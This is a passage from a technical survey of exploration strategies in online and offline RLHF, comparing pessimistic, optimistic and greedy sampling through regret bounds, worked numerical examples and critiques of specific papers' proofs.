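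The need for coverage also depends on using KL as the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Zhao, Ji and colleagues show that with the χ² divergence, the plain estimate reaches order 1/ε with no coverage coefficient. The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, while the χ² penalty grows roughly with the ratio itself. A policy that gives the rare response 23% of the time has a ratio of about 228 there, whose logarithm is only 5.4. Under χ², the penalty would usually outweigh the gain from favouring a rare response. Known results for the reversed KL divergence still rely on coverage. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) also reaches order 1/ε, but with pessimism and coverage of the optimal policy.

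### The plain estimate on a fixed dataset

Wu and colleagues prove that order 1/ε is also possible under the usual KL penalty without pessimism. Their offline method fits the reward by maximum likelihood and outputs its Gibbs policy. Under Bradley-Terry, it has a shortfall of at most ε with high probability once the number of comparisons reaches

6η·e^(2η+1)·C₀·log(N/δ)/ε,

where N is the number of candidate reward functions. The coefficient C₀ is the largest ratio between the probability that π_ref gives a pair of responses and the product of their frequencies in the dataset.

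Wu and colleagues describe this as single-policy coverage, but the covered policy is π_ref, not π⋆. This matters because no Gibbs policy gives a response more than e^η times as often as π_ref does. A dataset that covers π_ref therefore covers every Gibbs policy, though the coverage may be weaker by a factor of up to e^η per response, or e^(2η) per pair. The theorem still relies on coverage of every policy, which it derives from the largest ratio to π_ref that the KL penalty allows.

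With a million candidate functions, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and C₀ = 1, the bound requires about 20,000 comparisons at η = 1 and about 13 trillion at η = 10. Wu and colleagues also prove a version for general preferences, which need not come from a reward function. In that version, the factor multiplying C₀·log(N/δ)/ε is about 95,000 at η = 1, compared with 120 under Bradley-Terry.

The pessimistic bound can also grow exponentially with η, since C_π⋆ can be as large as e^η, but only if the optimal policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. In the three-response example, C_π⋆ is 2, while e^(2η) is nearly 500 million.

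These are upper bounds, so the plain estimate may need far fewer comparisons than the theorem requires. In the example, about 22,500 comparisons would include the rare response 45 times and reduce the standard error of its reward to 0.3, making a severe overestimate unlikely. The plain estimate also avoids computing an uncertainty for every response, which Wu and colleagues regard as its main practical advantage. Skipping that computation seems worthwhile when η is small, but when η is large, rare responses pose a real danger even if the bound overstates it.

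### Why pessimism can stall data collection

The argument for pessimism reverses once new labels arrive. If the estimated reward for a response is too high, the policy gives that response more often and collects labels that correct the error. Underestimates are harder to correct because the policy gives those responses less often and collects fewer labels for them. A penalty on uncertain responses adds to this problem, since it shrinks only when people label those responses but makes the policy give them less often.

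Suppose the rare response in the example has a true reward of 1, but a pessimistic learner estimates its reward as 0. The optimal policy produces this response 23% of the time, while the learner's policy produces it about once in 75,000 responses. Under Ji and colleagues' formula, the penalty falls to 0.5 after 77 observations of the response. If the learner's policy generates both responses in every comparison, collecting these observations takes about 2.9 million comparisons at that rate. Meanwhile, regret grows by 0.026 per round, or 26 every thousand rounds.

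The KL penalty prevents a complete stall, because a Gibbs policy for bounded rewards never gives zero probability to a response that π_ref can produce. Sampling the second response from π_ref helps much more. The rare response then appears about once per thousand comparisons regardless of its estimated reward, so 77 observations take about 77,000 comparisons, which is still slow. An optimistic bonus would instead make the policy sample responses with uncertain rewards more often.

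### Pessimism before and after collection

The stalling problem concerns the policies that collect data, so a pipeline can still use pessimism at the start and end. At the start, a developer may have an old dataset and need a first policy to deploy. The first algorithm of Xiong and colleagues suits this case because, with high probability, its policy is no worse than the reference policy. Later rounds of data collection can drop the penalty.

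Xiong and colleagues also analyse a mixed scheme that starts from an old dataset but uses no pessimism. Each round follows the steps listed in the first section, but the learner fits the reward to the old comparisons as well as the new ones. The scheme needs no deliberate exploration if the old data already cover the feature difference between the optimal policy and the reference policy. Their bound contains the term

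β·‖E_π⋆[φ] − E_π_ref[φ]‖,

with the norm computed from the old and new data together. New comparisons can only reduce this norm, and they should reduce it quickly as the main policy approaches π⋆. The analysis assumes that the old dataset is comparable in size to the new one. Xiong and colleagues consider this realistic and cite Llama 2, whose developers started with 1.5 million old comparisons and collected 1.4 million more.

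Once collection ends, the combined data are a fixed dataset, so the original case for pessimism applies again. The derivation above extends here even though earlier labels influenced which pairs people compared. The previous section bounded the gap error of any new pair, with high probability, by a multiple of its uncertainty U. Averaging this bound over a second response from π_ref gives a valid penalty Γ for the first response, up to a constant at each prompt. The shortfall of the final pessimistic policy is then at most 4η·E_π⋆[Γ²]. Unlike a regret bound, this bound applies to the one policy the developer releases.

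The guarantee is useful only if the collected data cover the optimal policy, and it has the same large constants as the likelihood bound. With only 1,000 comparisons, a developer would have to choose a smaller penalty by hand and give up the formal guarantee. The validation-set selection that Xiong and colleagues use needs no penalty, but it can only choose among policies the pipeline has already produced.

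## The case for optimistic exploration

A learner that samples only responses it already rates highly collects few labels on those it underrates, so it may never discover that they are better. Optimistic methods assign an uncertain response the highest reward consistent with the data, until labels show that this estimate is too high.

In the three-response example with η = 10 and a rare response whose true reward is 1, the pessimistic learner of the previous section needed about 2.9 million comparisons to observe that response 77 times. An optimistic learner given the other two rewards assigns the rare response a reward of 1, so its Gibbs policy samples that response 23% of the time and collects 77 observations of it in about 170 comparisons.

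If the rare response's true reward is 0, the optimistic policy's shortfall is 0.20 per round at first. But the response appears often under this policy, and its labels bring the optimistic reward down. Once that reward has fallen to 0.5, the policy gives the response only 0.2% of the time and the shortfall is 0.0008. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) state the general principle in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that an optimistic choice either earns a high reward or yields information that corrects the estimate.

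Exploration matters most when good policies lie far from the reference policy. Xiong and colleagues cite KL divergences above 25 between a model in training and its starting point. At a divergence of 25, a typical response from the trained policy is e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times as likely under that policy as under the reference policy. Samples from the reference policy will almost never include those exact responses, though they may include similar ones.

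### A bonus on the fitted reward

The simplest optimistic design is the bonus algorithm of Zhao and colleagues. It assumes that the learner observes a numerical reward for each response, not a comparison. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner draws a prompt, samples one response from π_t and observes its reward with some noise.
2. It fits R̂ to all rewards so far by least squares.
3. It computes a bonus b(x, a) = min(1, β·U(x, a)). Here U is the uncertainty from the section on regret bounds, applied to one response instead of a pair, and taken over only those reward functions that still fit the data. The width β has a square of order log(NT/δ).
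4. It uses the Gibbs policy for R̂ + b as π_{t+1}.

The proof mirrors the one for pessimism. With high probability, R̂ + b is at least as large as R⋆ everywhere, so its error Δ is never negative. The covariance that settled the pessimistic case now has the opposite sign, and the mean squared error is highest at the end of the path from π⋆ to π_t:

J(π⋆) − J(π_t) ≤ η·E_{π_t}[Δ²] ≤ 4η·E_{π_t}[b²].

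The second step holds because R̂ is off by at most b, so R̂ + b is off by at most 2b. The optimistic bound depends on errors at the responses that π_t gives, and the learner collects data from that policy. With pessimism, the bound instead depends on errors at the responses that π⋆ gives, so the dataset must already cover those.

Summing the squared bonuses over T rounds gives the bound of order η·d·log(NT/δ) from the section on regret bounds. Reaching an average shortfall of ε takes on the order of η·d·log N/ε samples, up to logarithmic factors. Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to problems with H successive decisions, which introduces an extra factor of H².

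Zhao and colleagues justify numerical rewards by pointing to the training of reasoning models, where a checker can mark an answer right or wrong. Human preference data rarely come in that form, but Zhao and colleagues expect known techniques to extend their result to comparisons. Wang and colleagues give such an extension, which measures uncertainty on pairs of responses.

### A second policy that seeks uncertainty

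Xiong and colleagues work with comparisons from the start and leave the main policy free of any bonus. Their second policy, the enhancer, does the exploring. With linear rewards, let u(π, π′) be the uncertainty between two policies, meaning the norm ‖E_π[φ] − E_π′[φ]‖ computed from the comparisons so far. Each round then works as follows:

1. The main policy π¹ is the Gibbs policy for the maximum-likelihood reward.
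2. The learner considers every policy π′ for which (1/η)·KL(π′‖π¹) ≤ β·u(π′, π¹). In other words, the possible information must be worth the cost of moving away from π¹.
3. Among these candidates, it picks as π² the one with the largest u(π′, π¹).
4. People compare responses from π¹ with responses from π².

The condition in the second step comes out of the regret calculation. For linear rewards, the decomposition of the shortfall used earlier gives, with high probability,

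J(π⋆) − J(π¹) ≤ β·u(π⋆, π¹) − (1/η)·KL(π⋆‖π¹).

The left-hand side is never negative, so π⋆ satisfies the condition and is a candidate. Since π² has the largest uncertainty of all candidates, u(π⋆, π¹) is at most u(π², π¹), and the shortfall of π¹ is at most β·u(π², π¹). Comparing π¹ with π² therefore reduces an uncertainty at least as large as u(π⋆, π¹), even though the learner does not know π⋆.

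This is a first-power bound, so it gives the slow rate. With k features and γ as the smallest slope of σ, multiplying the rounds and batch sizes given earlier gives order k²/(γ²ε²) labels, up to logarithms, or about 930,000 in the ten-feature case. Equivalently, the shortfall after n labels is guaranteed to be at most of order k/(γ·√n), which is the rate of √T regret. In return, the guarantee does not require an old dataset with good coverage.

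### One extra term in the DPO loss

Xie and colleagues build optimism into DPO without computing any uncertainty. Their method, XPO, starts from the fact that every policy implies a reward function. Taking logarithms in the formula for the Gibbs policy gives

R(x, a) = (1/η)·log(π_R(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + (1/η)·log Z.

DPO trains the policy whose implied reward gaps best explain the labels. In each round XPO compares one response from the current policy with one response ã from the reference policy. It then minimises the DPO loss plus

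α·[log π(ã₁|x₁) + … + log π(ã_t|x_t)],

where α is a positive weight. The extra term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy already gives.

Its connection to optimism appears when we average the logarithm of a Gibbs policy over reference responses:

(1/η)·E_π_ref[log π_R] = (1/η)·E_π_ref[log π_ref] − [(1/η)·log Z − E_π_ref[R]].

The first term on the right does not depend on R. In the bracket, (1/η)·log Z is the highest KL-regularised value attainable if R were the true reward, and E_π_ref[R] is the reference policy's own value under R. Minimising the extra term therefore favours reward functions under which the best policy improves most on the reference policy. The DPO loss keeps the chosen function close to those that fit the labels.

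Suppose the learner in the three-response example can choose between only two policies, one based on a reward of 0 for the rare response and the other on a reward of 1. The average of log π over reference responses is −2.51 for the first and −2.76 for the second, so each round adds about 0.25α to the second policy's advantage. If the rare response's true reward is 0, each comparison between it and another response raises the second policy's DPO loss, relative to the first, by about 0.12 on average. The second policy stays ahead in round t until people have made about 2αt such comparisons. The theorem sets α proportional to 1/√T, which allows on the order of √T of these comparisons over the whole run.

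The guarantee rests on coverability. For one prompt and a class of policies, the coverability coefficient is

C_cov = the smallest value, over all distributions μ, of the largest ratio π(a)/μ(a) across the policies and responses.

The coverage coefficient in the previous section compares each policy with π_ref. Coverability, C_cov, compares the whole class with the best possible distribution, which the learner never has to find. That distribution is proportional to the highest probability that any policy in the class gives each response, so C_cov is the sum of these highest probabilities. In the three-response example, if the class is all Gibbs policies with rewards between 0 and 1, C_cov is 2.96, while the largest ratio to π_ref is 957.

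Coverability never exceeds the number of possible responses, but for a language model that number is enormous. Coverability is small only if the policies in the class favour largely the same responses or spread their probability widely. Nobody has shown that real language models have this property.

Suppose the class contains N policies including the optimal one, rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and the implied rewards are at most V in absolute value. Then, with high probability, the best policy of the run has a shortfall of at most order

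(V + R_max)·e^(2R_max)·√(C_cov·log(NT/δ)·(log T)²/T).

The proof bounds the average shortfall by the same quantity, so regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. The bound has no factor exponential in η, whereas Xie and colleagues prove that DPO without deliberate exploration can need a number of rounds exponential in η. But the constants are again large. With V = R_max = 1, C_cov = 3, a million policies and δ = 0.05, the bound on the average shortfall is about 2 after a million comparisons, which exceeds the reward range, and about 0.1 after a billion.

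The policy that generates the second response also matters. Xie and colleagues report that if both responses come from the current policy, the method can fail to explore at large η, even when the reference policy covers the responses well. Their theorem allows the second response to come from π_ref, another fixed policy, or a randomly chosen past policy.

### A bonus for rarely seen responses

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, return to an explicit bonus. Their method, COPO, assumes linear rewards and considers all weight vectors within a confidence region around the maximum-likelihood estimate. For each policy it takes the most favourable weights in the region, which amounts to adding

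ξ·‖E_π[φ(x, a)]‖

to the fitted KL-regularised value, where ξ is the radius of the region. The next policy maximises this sum. With one comparison per round, their theorem states a regret of order k·√T/γ, up to logarithms.

According to Bai and colleagues, if every prompt-response pair has its own feature, the norm in the bonus is 1/√(N(x, a) + λ) for a single pair, where N(x, a) is the number of times the pair appears in the data. COPO adds the average of this norm over the policy's responses to the DPO objective. A response that has never appeared gets the full bonus of 1/√λ, and one that has appeared a hundred times gets about a tenth of that when λ = 1.

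The count formula would be correct if each label revealed the reward of one response, but a comparison gives information only about the difference between two responses' rewards. Bai and colleagues build the matrix Σ from feature differences, as comparisons require, but then use it to measure the features of single responses.

A case with one prompt and two responses shows the mismatch. After n comparisons between them, the squared norm for either response alone is

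1/(2λ) + 1/(2(λ + 2n)).

With λ = 4, the value in the theorem, this falls from 0.25 towards 0.125 as labels accumulate, but never below 0.125. The squared norm of the difference between the two responses, 2/(λ + 2n), does go to zero. The remaining 0.125 comes from the constant that the data cannot determine, which does not affect which policy is best. Bai and colleagues require the reward weights to sum to zero, which fixes one such constant, but every prompt has its own.

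The determinant argument from the section on regret bounds limits total uncertainty only when the learner measures uncertainty for the same kind of vector that it adds to Σ. A bonus on single responses breaks that condition, because each comparison adds the difference between two responses' features. The √T theorem therefore looks less secure for comparisons than its statement suggests. Subtracting a baseline from each response's features fixes the mismatch, but the learner must then collect comparisons against that baseline.

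### When optimism samples the wrong pair

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that a mismatch between the uncertainty and the comparisons can ruin a learner. Their first target is VPO, a method by Cen and colleagues. VPO fits a reward function by maximising the log-likelihood of the labels plus a multiple of

(highest attainable KL-regularised value under R) − (average of R under a fixed baseline policy).

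VPO uses the same kind of optimism as XPO, with a baseline the designer chooses in place of π_ref. But VPO samples both responses from the current policy, so people compare a response with a baseline response only when the current policy happens to produce one.

Suppose there are three responses, a₀ has reward 1, and a₁ and a₂ have reward 0. The reference policy gives all three equal probability, and the baseline gives a₀ more than half of its probability. The failure then unfolds in three steps:

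1. In the first round, both samples miss a₀ with probability 4/9. The label compares only a₁ and a₂, or one of them with itself.
2. The gap between a₀ and the others remains completely unknown. The optimistic fit makes the improvement over the baseline as large as possible, so it gives a₀ a reward of 0 and at least one of the others the maximum, R_max.
3. The next policy gives a₀ a probability of at most e^(−ηR_max). Almost certainly both samples miss it again, and the same fit returns.

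Li and Yan show that, when ηR_max is at least 3, the shortfall is at least one half in every round from the second to round e^(ηR_max)/2, with probability at least 0.16. Regret is therefore linear over an exponentially long horizon, even though the untrained reference policy gives a₀ one time in three. At η = 10 and R_max = 1, the horizon is about 11,000 rounds. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, Li and Yan cite penalty coefficients of 0.01 to 0.02, which correspond to η between 50 and 100. At η = 50, with the same R_max, the horizon would exceed 10²¹ rounds.

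XPO avoids this problem because its second response comes from π_ref, the policy against which it measures improvement. Li and Yan give a second example for samplers of this type. In it, a₀ has reward 0, a₁ has reward R_max and a₂ has reward R_max − 2. The reference policy gives a₁ and a₂ probability only 1/κ each. Nearly every comparison sets a₁ or a₂ against a₀, and a₀ loses. The learner then gives both responses the maximum reward and has no evidence about which is better. With probability at least 1/64, the shortfall is at least 0.01 in every round from the second until the smaller of κ and e^(R_max)/2.

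The second result is much weaker than the first. Its horizon grows exponentially with the reward range, not with η, and the example needs a range of at least 2. At R_max = 10 and κ = 10,000, the result covers 10,000 rounds, but a person would prefer a₁ to a₀ in all but about one of every 22,000 comparisons. The result does not contradict the guarantee for XPO, which already contains a factor of e^(2R_max).

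### Comparing successive policies

Li and Yan's remedy is to let the baseline move with the learner. In round t, their algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It samples one response from π_{t−1} and the other from π_t, and a person compares them.
2. It fits a reward function by maximising the log-likelihood plus a bonus, which is a weight α_t times the difference between the highest attainable value and the average reward under π_t.
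3. It uses the Gibbs policy for this reward as π_{t+1}.

The new policy π_{t+1} favours responses that might improve on π_t, and the next round compares these two policies. In the first example, if π_t gives mostly a₁ and a₂, the largest possible improvement comes from a₀, so the next policy favours a₀ and people compare a₀ with the others. In the second example, once the policies favour a₁ and a₂, people start comparing these two responses.

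The analysis covers a problem with no prompts and A separate responses. It describes the quality of the reference policy with two numbers, τ and κ. Whenever the odds that people prefer one response to another are at least τ, the reference policy must give the preferred response at least 1/κ times the probability of the other. With high probability, regret is then at most

(τ + κ^(1/η)·T^((η+1)/(2η+1))),

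times a polynomial in A, R_max and log T. In Li and Yan's own notation, where β is the penalty coefficient 1/η, the exponent of T is (β+1)/(β+2).

The exponent is 0.667 at η = 1 and 0.524 at η = 10, and it approaches one half as the penalty vanishes. The factor for a poor reference policy also shrinks as η grows. At κ = 10,000, it is 10,000 for η = 1 but only 2.5 for η = 10. The bound is therefore most useful when the penalty is weak (large η). For small η, the logarithmic bounds from earlier sections are far better.

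Li and Yan conjecture that any method without exponential factors must have regret that grows faster than √T, with an exponent that depends on the penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1, however, Wang and colleagues' later bound for comparisons is logarithmic in T and grows with η, but not exponentially. The kind of trade-off Li and Yan propose would therefore have to come from a large reward range. Li and Yan leave open whether their exponent is the best possible and how to extend the method to prompts. That extension is essential for language models. So is a way to use feedback on one response to learn about others, because a polynomial in the number of possible texts is still enormous.

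### Approximating uncertainty in a language model

Computing Zhao and colleagues' bonus for each response requires a search over all pairs of reward functions that fit the data. Finding Xiong and colleagues' second policy requires a search over policies, using an uncertainty term that has a formula only for linear rewards. Neither search is feasible for a large neural network, and Xiong and colleagues call uncertainty estimation for such networks an open problem.

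They suggest substitutes that developers already use to make the two responses differ. Anthropic's developers took the two responses from versions of Claude saved at different points in training, and the Llama 2 team also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. Another option is to sample n responses from the main policy and keep the one with the highest fitted reward. The KL divergence between the resulting policy and the main one is at most log n − (n−1)/n, or about 1.2 for n = 8, so the second policy stays close to the main one, as the theory requires. But this procedure selects responses for high estimated reward rather than uncertainty. The theorem does not cover any of these substitutes.

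COPO approximates the counts with a small neural network. Each time a prompt-response pair appears, the learner assigns it a fresh vector of random entries, each +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict that vector from the language model's internal representation of the pair. If a pair appears m times, the best prediction is the average of its m vectors, and the average squared entry of that prediction is about 1/m. The bonus is the square root of this average squared entry. Since similar pairs have similar representations, a new response can count as partly familiar, which exact counts would not allow. The regret theorem does not address whether this similarity matches uncertainty about human preferences. The theorem also keeps the reference policy fixed, while the implementation replaces it with the latest model after every round.

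XPO needs no uncertainty estimate and changes only one line of an existing DPO program. However, the theorem assumes that the learner finds the policy with the lowest loss, and the extra term makes that loss non-convex, so gradient descent may stop at a worse policy. Xie and colleagues expect this optimisation to get harder as η grows, which is also when deliberate exploration can help most.

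## The case for using the plain estimate

Optimism and pessimism both need a measure of uncertainty that nobody can compute exactly for a large language model. Wu et al. and Wang et al. argue that an online learner can do without this measure. Their learner fits the reward and uses the fitted values without adjustment. It still collects informative labels because the KL penalty keeps each of its policies random.

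Using the plain estimate is called greedy sampling. As Kang points out, "greedy" describes how the learner uses the reward estimate, not how it picks a response. The learner samples from the Gibbs policy for the estimate, so it also gives responses whose estimated reward is not the highest.

Without a KL penalty, a greedy learner can permanently abandon the better of two responses after one unlucky result. With η = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response half the time, this cannot happen, because the Gibbs policy gives each response at least 27% of the time for any estimated rewards between 0 and 1.

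### The algorithm

The greedy algorithm of Wu and colleagues runs the six-step round from the first section without additions, sampling one response from π_t and the other from π_ref. Each round therefore needs only an ordinary reward fit and KL-regularised policy update. Kang notes that online DPO produces the same sequence of policies if the optimisation is exact and DPO searches over exactly the Gibbs policies of the reward class.

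Kang's version, which samples all responses from π_t, can collect far fewer useful labels when the penalty is weak. In the two-response case, comparing a response with itself gives no information. Let p be the probability that π_t gives the first response. If the second draw comes from the even reference policy, half of all comparisons show both responses, whatever p is. If both draws come from π_t, the share is 2p(1−p). This is at least 39% at η = 1, but at η = 10 it falls to about one in 11,000 if the learner estimates the reward gap at its maximum of 1.

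### How far a Gibbs policy can move

The guarantee rests on a short lemma. Suppose R takes values between 0 and 1. By the formula for the Gibbs policy,

π_R(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) = e^(ηR(x, a)) / Z(x).

The numerator lies between 1 and e^η. Z(x) is the average of e^(ηR) over responses from π_ref, so it lies between 1 and e^η as well. The ratio is therefore at least e^(−η) and at most e^η. For two Gibbs policies, one can exceed the reference probability by at most a factor of e^η and the other can fall below it by at most the same factor, so

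π_{R₁}(a|x) / π_{R₂}(a|x) ≤ e^(2η).

These limits are nearly attainable. If the reference policy gives a response very rarely, a reward of 1 for that response and 0 for all others multiplies its probability by almost e^η, and swapping these rewards divides its probability by almost e^η.

The lemma lets the proof bound the average error under one policy using the average error under another. If f is never negative, its average under one Gibbs policy is at most e^(2η) times its average under any other. Without the KL penalty, no such factor exists, because the candidate policies are deterministic and two of them may have no response in common.

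### The proof for human comparisons

Wu and colleagues proved the first logarithmic regret bound for this algorithm. Their bound includes the eluder dimension as a factor, which Wang and colleagues removed in 2026. The proof by Wang and colleagues for Bradley-Terry feedback has four steps.

The first step is the pairwise bound from the section on regret bounds, which removes the constant that comparisons cannot determine. As before, let Δ = R̂_t − R⋆, and let p_γ be the Gibbs policy for γR̂_t + (1−γ)R⋆ with some γ between 0 and 1. Subtracting c(x), the average of Δ over responses from π_ref, gives

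J(π⋆) − J(π_t) ≤ η·E_{a¹∼p_γ}[(Δ(x, a¹) − c(x))²] ≤ η·S_t,

where S_t is the average squared gap error e_t(x, a¹, a²)² with a¹ from p_γ and a² from π_ref. The second inequality holds because Δ(x, a¹) − c(x) is the average gap error over a², and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares.

Subtracting c(x) may push the fitted reward outside the interval from 0 to 1. The ratio lemma still applies to p_γ, because γR̂_t + (1−γ)R⋆ stays inside the interval and produces the same policy.

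The second step bounds the expected error under the policies that collected the data. The likelihood argument in the section on regret bounds limits the squared errors on the comparisons that people actually made, and the proof has to convert this into a limit on expected errors. Fix one candidate reward function. Let Y_i be its squared error in preference probability on comparison i, and let μ_i be the expected value of Y_i just before the learner draws the prompt and responses. Since Y_i lies between 0 and 1, the expected value of e^(−Y_i) is at most

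1 − (1 − 1/e)·μ_i ≤ e^(−(1−1/e)·μ_i).

Multiplying these factors over the rounds and applying Markov's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ′,

the sum of μ_i ≤ 2·(the sum of Y_i) + 2·log(1/δ′).

The fitted function depends on the data, so the inequality has to hold for all N candidates and all rounds at once. This puts N and a power of T inside the logarithm. Converting errors in probability into errors in reward gaps adds a factor of 4e². Write E_i for the average over prompts, a¹ from π_i and a² from π_ref. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round t from the second on,

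E_1[e_t²] + … + E_{t−1}[e_t²] ≤ 24e²·L, where L = log(2NT³/δ).

The terms on the left all measure how wrong the current estimate, R̂_t, would be on comparisons collected by each of the earlier policies.

The third step uses the ratio lemma. Both p_γ and π_i are Gibbs policies for rewards between 0 and 1, so S_t ≤ e^(2η)·E_i[e_t²] for every earlier round i. We do not know which of these errors is small, but we know that their sum is limited. Averaging the inequality over all t − 1 earlier rounds gives

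S_t ≤ 24e²·e^(2η)·L/(t−1).

The final step adds up the rounds. In the first round S_1 is at most 4, because no gap error exceeds 2. For the others, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T−1) is at most 1 + log T. Therefore

Regret(T) ≤ 4η + 24e²·η·e^(2η)·(1 + log T)·L,

which is of order η·e^(2η)·log T·log(NT/δ).

The proof bounds the shortfall of each round separately, so it also covers the last policy. With η = 1, a million candidate functions and δ = 0.05, the policy after a million comparisons has a shortfall of at most about 0.08. The bound on the average shortfall over the same run is about 1.1, which is useless because no shortfall at η = 1 can exceed 0.5. This bound is larger because it includes the early rounds, where the bound on each round is far too large.

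### Replacing the eluder dimension

In their main text, Wu and colleagues state a Bradley-Terry regret bound of order e^η·d·log(NT/δ), where d is the eluder dimension. Their appendix derives the more explicit

4η·e^(2η+1)·d·log(NT/δ).

The constant in this expression is too small because the proof multiplies squared errors by 2e, but the slope of σ requires a factor of 4e². Correcting it does not change the order, so the 2025 and 2026 bounds depend on η in the same way. The 2026 bound has log T in place of d.

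The improvement comes from applying the ratio lemma to a different pair of policies. Wu and colleagues use it to move from p_γ to π_t, the policy of the same round. The responses from π_t are new, so Wu and colleagues still need the eluder dimension to relate the error on them to the error on old comparisons. Wang and colleagues move from p_γ directly to the earlier policies, where the likelihood argument has already bounded the error.

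The gain is largest for classes in which one response reveals little about another. In the earlier example, each of a million reward functions gives reward 1 to a single response and 0 to all others. The eluder dimension of this class is close to a million on a long run, so the 2025 bound is not useful until people have made many millions of comparisons. The 2026 bound replaces the eluder dimension with log T, which is only about 14 after a million rounds.

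Although the learner still cannot find the rewarded response without seeing it, this is possible because the new proof weights each error by how often a Gibbs policy can give the response, whereas the eluder dimension counts surprises on all responses equally. Suppose the reference policy gives all million responses equal probability. At η = 1, even the optimal policy gives the rewarded response less than three times in a million, so a learner that stays at the reference policy loses less than a millionth per round. At η = 20, the optimal policy gives it almost every time, and the same learner loses 0.31 per round. Finding the rewarded response now matters much more, and the bound accounts for this through the factor e^(2η), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

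For linear rewards with k features, the gain is more modest: up to logarithms, the bound grows like k instead of k².

Both bounds still depend on the size of the model through the factor log N, whose counterpart for neural networks typically grows with the number of adjustable weights. For a reward model with billions of weights, this factor alone could make either bound useless at any realistic number of labels.

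### Where the exploration comes from

In the proof, exploration is mostly due to the reference policy, although the phrase "implicit exploration" suggests that the learner's own policies produce the useful comparisons.

At a given prompt, the learner draws a¹ from π_i and a² from π_ref independently. The expected squared gap error is therefore

Var_{π_i}(Δ) + Var_{π_ref}(Δ) + (the difference between the two average errors)²,

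which is at least Var_{π_ref}(Δ). The first step of the proof bounded the shortfall by η times the average of (Δ − c)² under p_γ. Since p_γ exceeds π_ref by at most a factor of e^η, that average is at most e^η·Var_{π_ref}(Δ). Combining the two gives, for every earlier round i,

J(π⋆) − J(π_t) ≤ η·e^η·E_i[e_t²].

Neither paper takes this shortcut in its Bradley-Terry proof. The shortcut reduces the exponential factor in the regret bound from e^(2η) to e^η. At η = 10, the factor falls from 485 million to 22,000.

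The shortcut uses only the errors on responses from π_ref. If the learner drew both responses from π_ref in every round, the expected squared gap error would be 2·Var_{π_ref}(Δ), and the bound on each Gibbs policy's shortfall would be half as large. So the theorem shows that the randomness of the reference policy is enough for a logarithmic bound, though the bound grows exponentially with η. It does not show that sampling from the learner's improving policy speeds up learning.

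Kang's version draws both responses from π_t, so the reference policy no longer contributes directly. The same calculation, with c set to the average error under π_i, still gives a logarithmic bound, but with the factor e^(2η). This fits the two-response example at η = 10, where Kang's version rarely compared the two responses.

### A small simulation

Wu and colleagues compared greedy and optimistic sampling in a simulation with six possible responses. Prompts and responses were vectors of five random numbers, and the reward was linear in the products of their entries. With η = 1, the optimistic learner added a bonus of

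β·‖φ(x, a) − average features of responses from π_ref‖

to the fitted reward, with β = 0.3 or 0.5, and used the Gibbs policy for the sum to generate the first response. The second response came from π_ref in all cases. They repeated each run five times.

Regret grew at nearly the same rate for all the learners, though the greedy learner ended with slightly more. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger constant in the greedy bound. They saw a similar pattern with preferences that do not come from a reward function, using the best of several sampled responses as a stand-in for optimism. In further runs at η = 2 and η = 3, the greedy learner's regret also levelled off, but those runs included no optimistic learner for comparison.

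The simulation supports the claim that greedy sampling works under a strong KL penalty, but it is not a demanding test. At η = 1, no response's probability can fall below 37% of its reference value if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a bonus can add little. The bonuses were also small compared with the confidence width in the proof, √(4e·log(NT/δ)), which is about 9 even with a single candidate function, 100 rounds and δ = 0.05. A learner with β = 0.3 is much closer to the greedy learner than to the optimistic one in the theory, so one would expect similar curves.

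### What the proof requires

Wang and colleagues assume that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. The bound does not depend on how small that probability is, because a Gibbs policy can raise it by at most a factor of e^η. If the reference policy never gives a response, neither does the optimal policy, so the learner incurs no regret for missing it, however good it is.

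Rewards must also be bounded. If they span a range of B instead of 1, the factor e^(2η) becomes e^(2ηB), and σ is flatter at the largest reward gaps, so labels give less information about those gaps. The size of these factors in practice depends on the KL strength and reward scale developers use.

Realisability and exact fitting together ensure that the fitted function fits the labels at least as well as the true one. Small optimisation errors loosen the bound only slightly. If the fitted function's total log-likelihood falls short of the true function's by at most s, the bound on the summed squared errors in preference probability rises from 2·log(NT/δ) to 2·log(NT/δ) + s. But if s grows in proportion to the number of labels, the average error no longer goes to zero. The same can happen if the function class does not contain the true reward.

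The policy update has to be accurate as well. The ratio lemma holds for exact Gibbs policies, but it can fail if training drives some responses' probabilities almost to zero, even when the reward fit is perfect.

The reference policy and η must stay fixed. If the reference moved with every round, the learner's policy after m updates would be proportional to

π_ref·exp(η·(R̂_1 + … + R̂_m)),

and could differ from the original reference by a factor of e^(ηm). At η = 1, ten updates would raise the limit from 2.7 to about 22,000. The proof would then have no fixed factor with which to compare the current policy with the earlier ones.

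Finally, the prompts in every round must come from the same distribution. The lemma compares the probabilities of responses to one prompt, so it cannot correct for a change in the prompts. If people compared only answers to cooking questions in the first thousand rounds and the learner then had to answer legal questions, a small average error on the cooking comparisons would not imply a small error on the legal questions.

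## How the bounds depend on KL strength and reward range

The greedy bound grows as η·e^(2η), while the bound for a learner that seeks out uncertain responses grows as η·d, where d is the eluder dimension. Whether greedy sampling can replace deliberate exploration therefore depends on how large η is, and on whether the greedy learner's actual regret grows exponentially in η or the exponential factor comes only from the proof.

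### The constants in numbers

The previous section derived the greedy bound

4η + 24e²·η·e^(2η)·(1 + log T)·log(2NT³/δ).

The bound is informative only once it falls below the regret that even the worst learner could incur. One round costs at most η/2 for η up to 4, and at most 2 for larger η, so T is a convenient benchmark. With a million candidate functions and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below T after the following numbers of rounds:

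| η | e^(2η) | Rounds needed | Rounds needed with e^η instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.2 million | 370,000 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 45 billion | 200 million |
| 10 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 96 billion |

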